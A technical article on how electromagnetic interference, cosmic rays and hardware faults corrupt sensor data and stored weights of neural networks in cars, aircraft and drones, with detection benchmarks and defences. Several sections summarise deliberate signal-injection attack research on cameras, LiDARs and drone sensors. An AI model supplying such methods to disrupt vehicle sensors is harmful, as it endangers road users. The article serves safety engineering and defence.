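# Learned Models in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems: Robustness to Electromagnetic Interference and Hardware Faults

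## Disturbances, faults, errors and failures

An embedded system is a computer built into a larger machine to control some or all of it. Such systems operate car brakes, aircraft control surfaces and infusion pumps. Many now run a learned model, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers (weights) fitted to data during training. Most of these models are neural networks. A stray voltage, a cosmic ray or a worn-out part can change the data the computer holds or the arithmetic it does. Engineers have dealt with these problems for decades in machines that run conventional software, and a recent case in aviation involved thousands of aircraft.

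### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The aircraft lost about 100 feet of altitude, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) account reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa. The pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to preliminary data in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators. The pitch-down probably happened during a switchover of the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move the control surfaces on the tail and wings.

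Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Its alert to airlines, which The Air Current reviewed, concerned only the ELAC B unit with software version L104. Before the next flight, airlines had to load an earlier version or swap the unit for one that already had it, a job of about three hours. Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and fewer than 100 were left to modify by 1 December (Airbus, 2025). The US regulator, the FAA, counted 2,007 American-registered aircraft of these types, of which about 550 might need the change (*Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes*, 2026).

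The inquiry is still open, and investigators have not yet published a cause. The NTSB describes a concern with the design of the ELAC software as only a "possible contributing factor". In July 2026 the European regulator, EASA, replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which still rests on Airbus's preliminary assessment. The directive gives no reason for the malfunction, but describes a worst case in which the elevator moves enough to exceed the strength of the airframe.

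The solar part of Airbus's explanation fits the records badly. Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer, in the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), found no solar event of concern on 30 October and normal radiation for that altitude. The large solar storm of that autumn came on 11 November. The Belgian solar research centre SIDC therefore considers a cosmic ray the most plausible trigger (*Single Event Upset*). A single-event upset is a change in a stored bit, from 0 to 1 or back, caused by one particle strike. According to the centre, Airbus reached this explanation by elimination, after its engineers ran candidate scenarios on a test simulator with real aircraft computers attached and ruled out everything else. That is weaker evidence than a recording of the flipped bit. A 2008 case also gives reason for some caution. A Qantas A330 pitched down, injuring more than 100 people, and Australian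 investigators judged a single-event upset extremely unlikely. They traced the dive to spikes in the data from one sensor unit and a limitation in the software that processed them.

The A320 event did not involve a learned model. The ELAC runs conventional control software. The case is useful because airlines could make the aircraft acceptable again by putting older software on the same unit. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains how software can matter in a hardware event. Airliners normally run the same calculation on several redundant channels, which outvote the one that a particle has hit. Daniels, a safety engineer who worked on the A380's landing gear software, suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, with too little protection in the software itself. He calls this a guess. If he is right, the new software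 changed the effect that one flipped bit could have, even though the hardware stayed the same.

### A braking camera, from lens to brake

The terms are easier to follow in a smaller system, such as a car with automatic emergency braking, one forward camera and a neural network that detects pedestrians. The figures here are only for illustration.

1. **Sensor.** Light releases electric charge in each pixel of the image sensor, and a converter turns the charge into a number. The camera produces 30 such frames a second.
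2. **Link.** A cable carries the numbers to the computer as very fast changes of voltage.
3. **Memory.** The frame goes into working memory. A copy of the network's weights is already there, because the computer loaded it from permanent storage when the car started.
4. **Accelerator.** A chip with a large array of multipliers fetches pixels and weights and does the network's arithmetic. One complete run is an inference. It ends in a list of boxes, each with a score, such as 0.93 for "pedestrian".
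5. **Decision.** Conventional software compares the score with a threshold, checks that the pedestrian appears in several frames in a row, and estimates the time to collision. At a distance of 20 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, that is two seconds.
6. **Brake.** A command travels over the car's data network to the brake controller, which raises the pressure in the brake lines.

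*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and autonomous vehicles, divides these machines into layers: sensors, actuators and power supply at the bottom, then drivers and data buses, then perception and control, and remote services on top. Its central observation is that failures rarely stay in the layer where they began. It adds that the same perception model can be harmless on its own and hazardous once its output moves an actuator. A bad pixel in the braking camera affects only data in memory until step 6.

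### What a neural network stores and computes

A neural network consists of many small units that all do the same kind of sum. A unit takes some inputs x, multiplies each by its own weight w, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the total through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. With inputs 0.5 and 0.2, weights 2 and −1, and b = −0.3, the total is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the unit's output is 0.5. If a fault changed the weight 2 to −2, the total would be −1.5 and the output 0. But if the first input were 0, the wrong weight would have no effect.

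Units form layers, and the outputs of one layer (its activations) are the inputs of the next. Networks for images mostly use convolution, in which a small grid of weights slides across the picture and the accelerator repeats the same sum at every position. A layer that turns 64 grids of numbers into 64 new ones with 3-by-3 windows has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights, not counting the constants. If each output grid has 100 by 200 positions, the layer uses each weight 20,000 times per frame and does about 737 million multiplications. A network may have dozens of such layers.

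A training program sets the weights. It repeatedly shows the network labelled images, measures how wrong the output is and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the mistake. In most vehicles the weights then stay fixed until the maker sends an update. They form a large table of numbers, each stored as a pattern of perhaps 8, 16 or 32 bits, and hardly any of them has a meaning of its own. An engineer knows which values are possible for a car's speed and can write a check for it. An individual weight has no such physical limit, although a value far larger than its neighbours would look suspicious.

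The computer holds three kinds of data during an inference. The first is the weights, which stay the same from frame to frame. The second is the pixels and activations, which are new for each frame. The third is the data any computer needs: instructions, memory addresses, and the settings that fix the size and order of the accelerator's operations. A disturbance can alter any of this data.

### Fault, error, failure

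Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, mostly following the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is a physical or logical defect, an error is the wrong internal state that it produces, and a failure is the wrong service that results.

Suppose one cell in the braking camera's working memory has a manufacturing flaw and always reads 0. The flaw is a fault, and it stays dormant as long as the correct data have a 0 there. If the maker then sends retrained weights and one of them needs a 1 in that cell, the accelerator fetches a wrong number, which is an error. The error may spread from the weight to a neuron's output and on to the pedestrian score. If the score drops below the threshold and the car does not brake for the person ahead, the system has failed. Laprie's *Dependability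 and Resilience of Computing Systems* calls the step from fault to error activation and the step from error to failure propagation. The failure then becomes a fault in whatever depends on the failed part, a step called causation.

Because of the last step, whether an event is called a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the system boundary. A missed pedestrian is a failure of the camera computer but so far only a fault in the car as a whole, because a radar may still detect the person and trigger the brake. The chain can also stop earlier, which engineers call masking. For example, a wrong pixel may lie in a patch of sky, or the function f may turn both the right total and the wrong one into zero. The opposite case, silent data corruption, is troublesome because the computer outputs a wrong score without signalling an error.

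### How long a fault lasts, and what it disturbs

A transient fault has a temporary cause, such as a spike on the supply line. A permanent fault stays until somebody repairs or replaces the part. An intermittent fault comes and goes. For example, a cracked solder joint may open when the car is hot or on a rough road and close again in the workshop, which makes it very hard to find.

The duration of a fault is a poor guide to the duration of the error it causes. A particle passes through a memory cell in far less than a microsecond, but the bit it flips stays wrong until something writes to the cell again. In the braking camera, a flipped bit in a pixel lasts one frame, about 33 milliseconds, before the next frame overwrites it. The same flip in a weight can last until the computer reloads the weights, possibly for the rest of the drive. Some chips store their own wiring plan in memory cells.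 A wrong bit there persists until a repair process or a full reload rewrites it (Airways Magazine, *How Solar Storms and Cosmic Radiation Impact Aircraft Maintenance Operations*), so a unit can restart without reporting a problem and still contain the error.

Disturbances also differ in their effects inside the chip. The simplest effect is a changed stored bit. A disturbance may instead send a short false pulse through the logic gates that add and multiply. Gates do not store anything, so the pulse disappears unless it reaches a storage element just as the chip's clock makes that element take in a new value. In that case, the false value is stored like any other bit. Third, a strike or a voltage spike can upset a control circuit, so that the accelerator stops, hangs or restarts. This loss of function is easier to detect than a wrong weight, because a simple timer can detect that a processor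 has stopped responding, whereas a processor with one wrong weight keeps producing scores on schedule.

Daniels uses the common terms "soft error" for a temporary upset and "hard error" for permanent damage to the chip. A single particle can cause either. In *Struck by a cosmic ray*, Dyer describes how a particle can flip a bit or cause a current strong enough to burn out the device.

### Where disturbances come from

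An electromagnetic disturbance is an unwanted field, voltage or current that may disrupt electronics, and electromagnetic interference (EMI) is the degraded operation that it causes. Some disturbances come from equipment designed to transmit, such as broadcast masts, radar, two-way radios and phones. Others are a side effect of power electronics. The inverter of an electric car switches the battery's current on and off thousands of times a second, and each abrupt edge contains frequencies far above the switching rate. Static electricity is another source. A person who has walked over a dry carpet can carry several thousand volts, and the discharge current into a connector rises within about a nanosecond. Dips in the supply voltage slow down logic gates, so when a starter motor pulls the battery voltage down, a multiplication may not finish before the clock edge at which its result is stored.

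*Impact of electromagnetic interference on the functional safety of smart power devices* (Deutschmann, Winkler and Kastner, 2018) reports that modern cars have up to 150 electronic control units, and that units that pass their tests individually can still cause problems when combined in one vehicle. It lists resulting recalls. Chrysler recalled vehicles in 2012 because electrical spikes at the restraint control module set off airbags. In early 2013, Toyota recalled more than a million Corolla-series cars because inductive interference could cause a short circuit in the airbag unit and fire the airbag; there were 18 confirmed injuries in the United States. These cases involved conventional controllers, and the failures were obvious when they occurred.

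Cosmic rays hitting the upper atmosphere produce showers of neutrons and other particles, which can reach a circuit without a wire or antenna. An airliner at cruising height has most of the shielding air below it. SIDC reports that, during the storm of 11 November 2025, researchers estimated that aircraft memory could suffer around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte. At that rate, a network with 25 million one-byte weights (a fortieth of a gigabyte) would collect about 1.5 flipped bits an hour. The estimate is for the peak of a rare storm, when radiation was nearly ten times its usual level, and error rates vary widely between types of memory. Rates are much lower on the ground, but a carmaker has to consider the total across millions of cars.

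Ageing can cause faults without any outside event. Transistors slow down over years of use, current gradually thins the metal tracks inside a chip, and repeated heating and cooling cracks solder. People can also interfere deliberately, by jamming a radio link or by holding a small coil near a chip and sending a magnetic pulse through it. Testers use the same pulse to find weak points. An attack can closely resemble an accident physically, but the attacker chooses the time and place, so a failure rate based on chance no longer applies.

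### How the energy gets in

Conducted interference needs a conductor that both circuits share. If a motor driver and the camera computer return their current through the same ground wire, a jump in the motor's current shifts the computer's zero-volt reference. A centimetre of wire has an inductance of roughly 10 nanohenries. The voltage along it is the inductance times the rate of change of the current, so a current that rises by 1 ampere in 10 nanoseconds produces about 1 volt, which is close to the voltage at which many chips run their logic.

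The same current can also disturb a circuit that it does not touch. Any signal wire and its return path form a loop, and Faraday's law gives the voltage that a changing magnetic field induces around it:

V = −dΦ/dt

Here Φ is the magnetic flux through the loop. For a uniform field B at right angles to a flat loop of area A, it is B × A, and the minus sign only gives the direction of the voltage. If the wire with the rising 1-ampere current is about 2 centimetres from a loop of 10 square centimetres, the field at the loop grows by about 10 microteslas in 10 nanoseconds, or 1,000 teslas per second. Multiplying by the area, 0.001 square metres, again gives about 1 volt. If the current took a microsecond to rise, the voltage would be a hundredth of that. The voltage depends as much on how fast the current changes as on how large the change is, so engineers worry about fast switching edges. They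 also run the return wire close beside the signal wire to keep the loop area small.

A magnetic field that oscillates at frequency f with peak value B induces a peak voltage of 2πfBA in a loop of area A. The formula holds while the loop is small compared with the wavelength. At 100 megahertz the wavelength is 3 metres, and a car's wiring is longer than that. The cable harness then acts as a receiving antenna, as Deutschmann and colleagues point out, and conducts the energy it picks up to the pins of the chips. In most real cases, energy likewise arrives through the air and then travels along a wire to the chip. EMC engineers often reserve the word "radiation" for distant sources and speak of inductive or capacitive coupling when the source is close.

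### Whether the model needs its own assessment

Two engineering disciplines already deal with these problems. Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) is the ability of equipment to work in its electromagnetic environment without disturbing other equipment, and manufacturers demonstrate it with emission and immunity tests. Functional safety concerns the harm that can result when a control system malfunctions. The trade publication Interference Technology contrasts it with basic safety, which covers dangers such as electric shock and fire. The main functional safety standard for cars is ISO 26262. Engineers who follow it trace how hardware can fail, estimate how often it will, and show that the system detects or tolerates enough of those failures.

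Suppose the braking camera's computer has been through both assessments, and its maker knows how often the memory flips a bit, what share of the flips the hardware corrects, and how the unit behaves in a strong radio field. The model that runs on the computer may still need a fault assessment of its own. The stuck memory cell did no harm until retrained weights were loaded, and the A320's computers apparently became vulnerable through a change of software. One could argue that a separate assessment is unnecessary because every fault described here occurs in hardware, a network is only more data for that hardware to hold, and an analysis that treats each uncorrected error as dangerous will cover any model. But if two networks on the same chip respond very differently to the same flipped bit, a figure for the chip alone leaves out something a safety engineer needs to know.

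## How interference corrupts sensor data

A voltage induced in a camera's wiring can change the image before the network receives it. The network's weights and arithmetic are still correct, but its input is wrong. Sensor corruption here means data that are well formed but no longer describe the scene. A corrupted frame in this sense arrives on time, with the expected number of rows and columns and a permitted value for every pixel, so software that checks only those properties will accept it.

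### Corruption, noise, weather and adversarial examples

Every image sensor adds small random errors to its pixels. The typical size of this ordinary noise is known, and the training images already contain it. Rain and fog change the light before it reaches the lens, so the data still match what arrived at the camera, and a second camera on the same windscreen would record much the same. An adversarial example is an input that someone has optimised to fool a model, for instance by calculating which small change to the pixels alters the output most.

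Suppose a frame from the braking camera loses four rows on the way to the computer. Lower rows move up to fill the gaps, a few rows from a neighbouring frame are added at the bottom, so the frame keeps its full height, and two purple strips cross the picture. Random noise would not produce sharp-edged strips across the whole width. Weather cannot be the cause, because the light at the lens was normal. The frame is not an adversarial example, because nobody calculated the strips to defeat the detector.

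The last distinction depends on how the frame was produced, which the picture alone does not show. An attacker who tried many combinations of lost rows on a copy of the detector, then reproduced the best one, would have made an adversarial example with the same purple strips. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports first attempts at hiding or inventing a chosen object, though most of its experiments did not target a particular one. The boundary with noise is also less sharp than the four-row example suggests, because interference can scatter wrong dots over a picture, and a light scatter would be hard to tell from noise in a single frame.

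### From light to a coloured strip

The pixels of an image sensor are photodiodes, which measure light but not its colour, so each one has a red, green or blue filter over it. The usual arrangement, the Bayer pattern, alternates rows of blue and green filters with rows of green and red ones. Many sensors have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the rows one after another. While the sensor reads one row, it exposes the next.

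If interference induces a voltage before the converter turns a pixel's charge into a number, that voltage adds to the pixel's signal. If a full scale of 1 volt corresponds to 1,024 steps, an extra 50 millivolts raises a pixel by about 51 steps. The sensor reads rows in sequence, so an oscillating disturbance adds a different amount to each row and produces bands in the picture. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced half-transparent red, green and blue bands over street scenes that remained recognisable. Because no rows went missing, they think the signal probably acts on the pixels directly, but they have not yet traced the mechanism.

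After conversion, the sensor sends each row down the cable as a packet with a checksum, a short number that the receiver uses to check whether the data arrived intact. The checksum does not protect against the rainbow bands because the sensor calculates it from pixel values that are already wrong, so the two match.

Interference corrupts data on the cable differently. The cable carries each signal on a pair of wires with opposite voltages, and the receiver subtracts one from the other. A disturbance that adds the same voltage to both wires cancels out. For example, a 0 might be a difference of −0.2 volts and a 1 a difference of +0.2 volts. If interference adds 0.50 volts to one wire but only 0.25 to the other, the difference for a 0 becomes +0.05 volts, and the receiver reads a 1. Jiang, Ji and colleagues saw such a leftover disturbance on an oscilloscope. They also held a magnetic probe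 over each of three places on a camera system in turn, shielding the other two, and the picture broke up only when the probe was over the cable.

They then found that the receiver, a chip on a Raspberry Pi (a small hobby computer), discards the damaged row because its checksum fails. The chip leaves no gap, so the next good row takes the missing row's place. One raw file that should have had 384,000 bytes was 3,072 bytes short, a little under four rows.

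The program that reconstructs the colours does not know about the loss. It assumes that odd lines in memory hold blue and green values and even lines hold green and red ones. If rows 2 and 5 are missing, the memory looks like this:

| Line in memory | Colours the program assumes | Row actually stored there | Colours of that row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue, green | 1 | blue, green |
| 2 | green, red | 3 | blue, green |
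| 3 | blue, green | 4 | green, red |
| 4 | green, red | 6 | green, red |

Lines 2 and 3 are wrong. Suppose they show a patch of road with raw readings of 60 for red, 100 for green and 70 for blue. The program treats the green readings as red and blue, and the red and blue readings as green. It gets 100 for red, about 65 for green and 100 for blue, which is purple. Losing a second row restores the order, so a strip begins at one lost row and ends at the next. Twenty strips need at most 40 lost rows, about 2 per cent of the 1,944 rows in a common 5-megapixel sensor.

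The checksum thus makes the picture worse in one respect, because when it detects a few wrong bits in one row, the receiver's response gives wrong colours to every row down to the next loss. A receiver could keep the colours in order by filling the gap with the row two lines above. The chip also sets a status bit when a row fails, but this helps only if a program reads the bit before the frame goes to the network. Jiang, Ji and colleagues produced strips in eight commercial camera systems of five kinds, but they traced the cause in detail only on the Raspberry Pi. Cars often use a shielded cable with additional chips at both ends, and those chips may treat a damaged row differently.

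### What the strips do to detection

Real damaged pictures are slow to collect, so researchers simulate them. Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, took 10,000 annotated driving pictures from the public BDD100K collection and divided them at random into four groups. They left one group unchanged and drew strips with swapped colours across the pictures in the other three, with 1 to 6 strips per picture in one group, 7 to 12 in another and 13 to 20 in the third. They tested three networks, each of which draws a box around every vehicle and marks the area of road where the car may drive.

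The score for the boxes is mAP50. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real vehicles that have a correct box. A lower confidence threshold usually finds more vehicles but also adds false boxes. Each threshold gives one pair of precision and recall, and the area under the curve through these pairs is the average precision. mAP50 is the mean of the average precision over all object classes, and a perfect detector scores 1. The score for the drivable area is mIoU, the IoU between the marked pixels and the true ones, averaged over the classes.

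The network HybridNets had these scores in clear weather:

| Strips per picture | Vehicle detection (mAP50) | Drivable area (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.755 | 0.908 |
| 1–6 | 0.647 | 0.889 |
| 7–12 | 0.439 | 0.842 |
| 13–20 | 0.250 | 0.790 |

The other two networks fell to 0.291 and 0.255 for vehicles with the most strips. The measure covers every threshold, while a car uses only one, so a score of 0.250 does not mean that the network missed three quarters of the vehicles. Liao and colleagues also merged cars, buses, trucks and trains into a single class, so the figures do not cover pedestrians. Each severity has its own pictures, so a small part of any difference may come from the pictures rather than the strips. This is unlikely to explain a fall of half a point in clear weather, where each group had roughly 1,300 pictures, but it could matter more in snow, where each had fewer than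 200.

Detection scores fell much more than drivable-area scores, partly because of how the two tasks are scored. The road is one large region, and if the network misses a tenth of it, the IoU for the road is still 0.9. A distant car may be 20 pixels high, so one strip can cover all of it, and the detector then either finds the car or misses it entirely.

Tests on other tasks support this explanation. In *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) tested instance segmentation, in which a network marks the pixels of each object separately. Its score fell by 10 to 53 per cent, similar to the 19 to 51 per cent drop for detection, so marking pixels is not in itself safer than drawing boxes. A large target does seem to help. Scores for classifying a whole picture fell by 16 to 31 per cent. Depth estimates barely changed,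 although the researchers warn that their scoring method may have hidden some of the damage.

A network can make a serious mistake even when its road score falls only slightly. Liao and colleagues show examples in which the strips make a network mark the oncoming lane as drivable. One wrong lane barely changes the average score, but a planner that relied on the network's output could steer into traffic. They also found that detection losses were largest on highways, at 71 per cent with the most strips, compared with 59 per cent in city streets. They suggest this is because cluttered streets force a network to rely on finer details. Vehicles on highways may also be farther away and so appear smaller.

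### Different models, different losses

The same damaged pictures can affect two detectors very differently. In *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) took 94 pairs of pictures from a bridge over a road, each pair with one normal picture and one taken under interference. They added 85 pairs from the GlitchHiker experiments, which show street scenes replayed on a monitor. After further training on the normal pictures, the detector YOLOv8 lost 37 and 45 percentage points of mean average precision on the two sets. Co-DETR, a transformer-based detector, lost less than 2 points on either. On the bridge pictures, YOLOv8 missed 92 objects and reported 38 that were not there. Of these false detections, 34 were trucks, apparently because YOLOv8 mistook large striped areas for the side of a truck. Co-DETR missed eight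 objects and reported one that was not there.

The contrast probably overstates Co-DETR's advantage. The researchers had trained the models on undamaged versions of the test pictures, and a model that has learned where the objects are in one version can find them more easily in the other. Without this extra training, Co-DETR fell from 31.6 to 26.8 per cent on the bridge pictures, and YOLOv8 fell from 26.9 to 21.0. These are relative losses of 15 and 22 per cent, a much smaller gap.

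Transformers do not always do better either. In the simulations of Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, the transformer DETR lost 51 per cent of its score, while YOLOv8 lost only 19 per cent. The rainbow bands reduced the mAP50 of the six detectors tested by Zhang, Wang and colleagues by between 5 and 18 per cent. One small YOLO model's precision rose from 0.736 to 0.810, while its recall fell from 0.750 to 0.555. It drew fewer boxes and a larger share of them were correct, but the drop in recall makes this a bad trade for a braking system. These results do not reliably rank the designs, but they show that an engineer cannot assume a loss measured on one detector will apply to another.

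### How far the simulation matches real interference

Liao and colleagues checked their simulation against 300 pictures taken under real interference. An earlier team had made these by displaying 100 ordinary photographs on a monitor and photographing each at three levels of interference. Liao's team drew the same number of strips in the same positions on the originals, then compared how much performance about a dozen detectors lost on the real and simulated versions. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave p-values from 0.373 to 0.950, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The team concluded that the real and simulated pictures do not differ significantly.

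That does not prove that they match. A p-value of 0.4 means that if there were no true difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 40 per cent of the time. A test with few data points often gives such a value even when a difference exists. Suppose the losses of twelve detectors have a standard deviation of 0.1. Any gap below about 0.08 would then be non-significant in a t-test that does not pair each detector with itself, and a gap of 0.08 in mAP50 is not negligible. An equivalence test would suit the question better. The researchers would first set the largest gap they consider harmless, then check whether the plausible range of the true gap lies within it.

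Comparing the pictures directly gives stronger support. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues identified the rows missing from each real picture, removed the same rows from a clean one, and scored the similarity of the two from 0 to 1. Raw pictures scored about 0.9, the same as two undisturbed shots of one scene, but only about 0.5 when the simulation dropped rows at random. After colour reconstruction, the scores were 0.80 for matched rows and 0.67 for random ones.

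The simulation reproduces the damage well when given the lost rows, but it cannot predict which rows a given disturbance will destroy, as Zhang, Cheung and colleagues acknowledge. They also used one standard method of colour reconstruction, while camera makers add their own processing and usually keep it secret. Liao's method is even simpler, since it swaps colours inside each strip and leaves the rest of the picture in place. The fall to 0.250 is a reasonable estimate of what 13 to 20 strips do to one network, but it does not show how often a car would encounter them.

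### Light-shielded pixels as an alarm

Many image sensors have columns of pixels that are identical to the rest except for an opaque cover. The camera uses them to measure what "black" looks like at the current temperature. Their values should hardly change, whatever the scene. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (September 2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues proposed using these pixels to detect interference. The covered pixels share the exposure and readout of their row, so a disturbance that reaches the row also reaches them. When a row fails its checksum, its covered pixels are lost too, but neighbouring rows, which the sensor exposes or reads at nearly the same time, are likely to show the disturbance.

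The method calculates the standard deviation of the covered pixels in a frame and raises an alarm above a threshold. The standard deviation averaged 1.5 without interference and 40.4 with it. On a Raspberry Pi, the check takes about 0.135 milliseconds per frame. The team tested four sensor models and reported an area under the curve of up to 99.6 per cent, which is the probability that a randomly chosen disturbed frame has a higher standard deviation than a randomly chosen clean one. The paper's results also list the equal error rate, measured at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. It was 0.027 for the sensor with the best area under the curve and 0.009, 0.012 and 0.042 for the other three. The abstract gives the rate as "as low as 0.027", although two of the sensors had lower rates.

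At 30 frames a second, an error rate of 0.027 would mean almost 3,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to wait for several alarms in a row. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the chance of missing 30 disturbed frames in a row is 0.027³⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷. This assumes that the frames are independent, but an alarm that misses one frame because the disturbance is weak or comes from an awkward angle will probably miss the next for the same reason. If misses always came together, the chance of missing all 30 would still be 0.027. The true value lies between these extremes, and estimating it would require longer recordings.

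The experiments also do not show that the method would work in a car. Sensor makers seldom give users access to the covered pixels, so the researchers covered ordinary pixels as substitutes. The antenna was 5 to 20 centimetres from the sensor. At 20 centimetres, both the strips and the difference in the covered pixels disappeared. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the alarm does not go off when interference is harmless. That is plausible, but they did not test a strong source at a greater distance. All four sensors ran on the same hobby computer, at temperatures between 14 and 50 °C, in a laboratory without the motors and inverters of an electric car, so the false-alarm rate near such equipment is unknown. Weak interference changed the covered pixels even when the strips were barely visible, and an alarm that reacts to harmless interference could make a car brake or hand over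 control unnecessarily.

### LiDAR and inertial sensors

A LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses. If a pulse leaves at time t₀ and its echo returns at t₁, the distance is

R = c(t₁ − t₀)/2

where c is the speed of light. An error of 0.67 nanoseconds in the timing shifts a point by 10 centimetres. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, exposed five commercial LiDARs to deliberate interference. Depending on the device and the signal, distances became wrong by about 10 centimetres, points vanished, or false points appeared, more than 16,000 of them in one case.

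Small distance errors did little harm. When Jin and colleagues added random errors of up to 10 centimetres to recorded driving data, five detectors kept over 92 per cent of their normal score, and those that also used camera images generally lost least. Missing points did much more harm. In trials at under 10 kilometres per hour, with the interference source in a car driving close behind the LiDAR, the detector failed to find that car in 436 of 500 frames. The team has not tested a commercial autonomous vehicle, which would have other sensors and safety checks.

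The LiDAR's fault protection caused some of these effects. The device monitors its temperature, supply voltage and motor, and may discard its points or switch off when a reading suggests a fault. Interference with the monitoring circuits can trigger this response even when the laser and receiver are working properly. Two LiDAR models shut down and stayed off until someone restarted them. A complete shutdown does not meet the definition of sensor corruption because no data arrive, and the car's computer can detect it easily.

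Drones depend on an inertial measurement unit, which senses rotation and acceleration. In *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2023) explain that a drone with false readings cannot hold its attitude and crashes. Their experiments, like the camera experiments, disturbed the connection between the sensor and the computer. The most sensitive frequency depended on the controller board, and changing the sensor made no difference. They demonstrated the effect on real drones, but remote tests on commercial models were harder because regulations confined them to a shielded chamber, which also blocked GPS. According to the team's notes, *Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones*, one drone could not hover without GPS and another needed at least 15 metres of height.

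### Radar and everyday interference

Of the sensors covered here, only radar has interference measurements that concern ordinary traffic. A car's radar sends out a radio signal of steadily rising frequency, called a chirp, and compares the echo with it. Other cars' radars use the same frequency band, and their chirps raise the noise in the receiver. In tests at General Motors, Longman, Mardiks and colleagues exposed radars to interference from as many as 30 others (*Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources*, 2026). In one outdoor test, 15 interfering radars raised the noise by 6.5 decibels, a factor of about 4.5. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so the maximum range falls by a factor of 1.45 (the fourth root of 4.5), or 31 per cent. On another radar, with more interferers, the range fell from 200 metres to 80.

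The radar's processing determined whether interference produced phantom objects or missed ones. A radar with a fixed detection threshold reported many objects that did not exist, because interference raised the noise above the threshold. Another, which raised its threshold along with the noise, reported no false objects but missed weak real ones. Longman and colleagues consider present levels of interference manageable but expect this to change as more cars carry several radars. In their simulations of dense traffic, where most cars had a full set of radars, the chance of detecting a target fell below 20 per cent without countermeasures.

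A lost frame is not always a failure. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar* (2026) simulates congested traffic with future radars and counts a failure only after three lost frames in a row, each with at least a fifth of its chirps corrupted. By contrast, the braking camera requires a pedestrian to appear in several frames, so a single corrupted frame could delay braking.

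For cameras, LiDARs and inertial sensors, nearly all the evidence comes from experiments that caused interference deliberately. Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed more than 80 studies of deliberate interference and found far more demonstrations of attacks than work on defences, even though most electronic devices must pass EMC tests. Experimenters usually search for the frequency at which a circuit is most sensitive and place the source close to the circuit, two conditions that an accidental source would rarely meet together.

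The same damage may also occur in everyday use. Owners of Raspberry Pi cameras and of Google and Apple phones have posted pictures with purple stripes, and some suspected interference, but nobody measured the source. Jiang, Ji and colleagues reproduced similar stripes with a static-discharge gun aimed at the camera's cable. Static discharge is common in cars, so this kind of damage can occur without an attacker. None of the camera studies counted lost rows during ordinary driving, so a safety engineer cannot use them to estimate a failure rate.

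## How flipped bits change a model's stored weights

A disturbance can also flip a bit in one of the network's stored weights while leaving the picture intact. How much the weight changes depends on which bit flipped and on the number format, the rule for converting bits into a value. Embedded networks mostly use 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point numbers, or 8-bit or 4-bit integers.

### Floating point and integers

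A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, eight bits for an exponent e, and 23 bits for a fraction m between 0 and 1. Its value is

(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + m)

This is scientific notation in base 2, and the exponent sets the order of magnitude. The 16-bit version has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, and it subtracts 15 from the stored exponent instead of 127. Its largest finite magnitude is about 65,500, compared with 3.4 × 10³⁸ for the 32-bit version. If the exponent bits are all ones, the value is infinity when the fraction is zero and otherwise "not a number" (NaN), which is what a computer returns for 0 divided by 0.

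An 8-bit integer covers −128 to 127, and a 4-bit integer covers −8 to 7. Trained weights are mostly fractions between −1 and 1, so the maker has to quantise them, which means mapping each weight r to an integer q:

q = round(r/S) + Z

The scale S is how much the weight changes when the stored integer q increases by one, and the zero point Z is the integer that represents 0. The computer recovers the weight r as r ≈ S(q − Z), with some error from rounding. A whole layer, or each of its output channels, usually shares one scale. An 8-bit model needs a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit one, and its accuracy is often almost the same.

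### One flip in the weight 0.5

In 32-bit floating point, a weight of 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126 (01111110 in binary) and a fraction of zero. With a scale of 1/128 and a zero point of 0, the same weight is the signed 8-bit integer 64, or 01000000. The top bit of a signed 8-bit integer counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32 and so on down to 1.

| Format of the weight 0.5 | Bit that flips | New value |
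|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| | lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| | top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| 16-bit floating point | top exponent bit | 32,768 |
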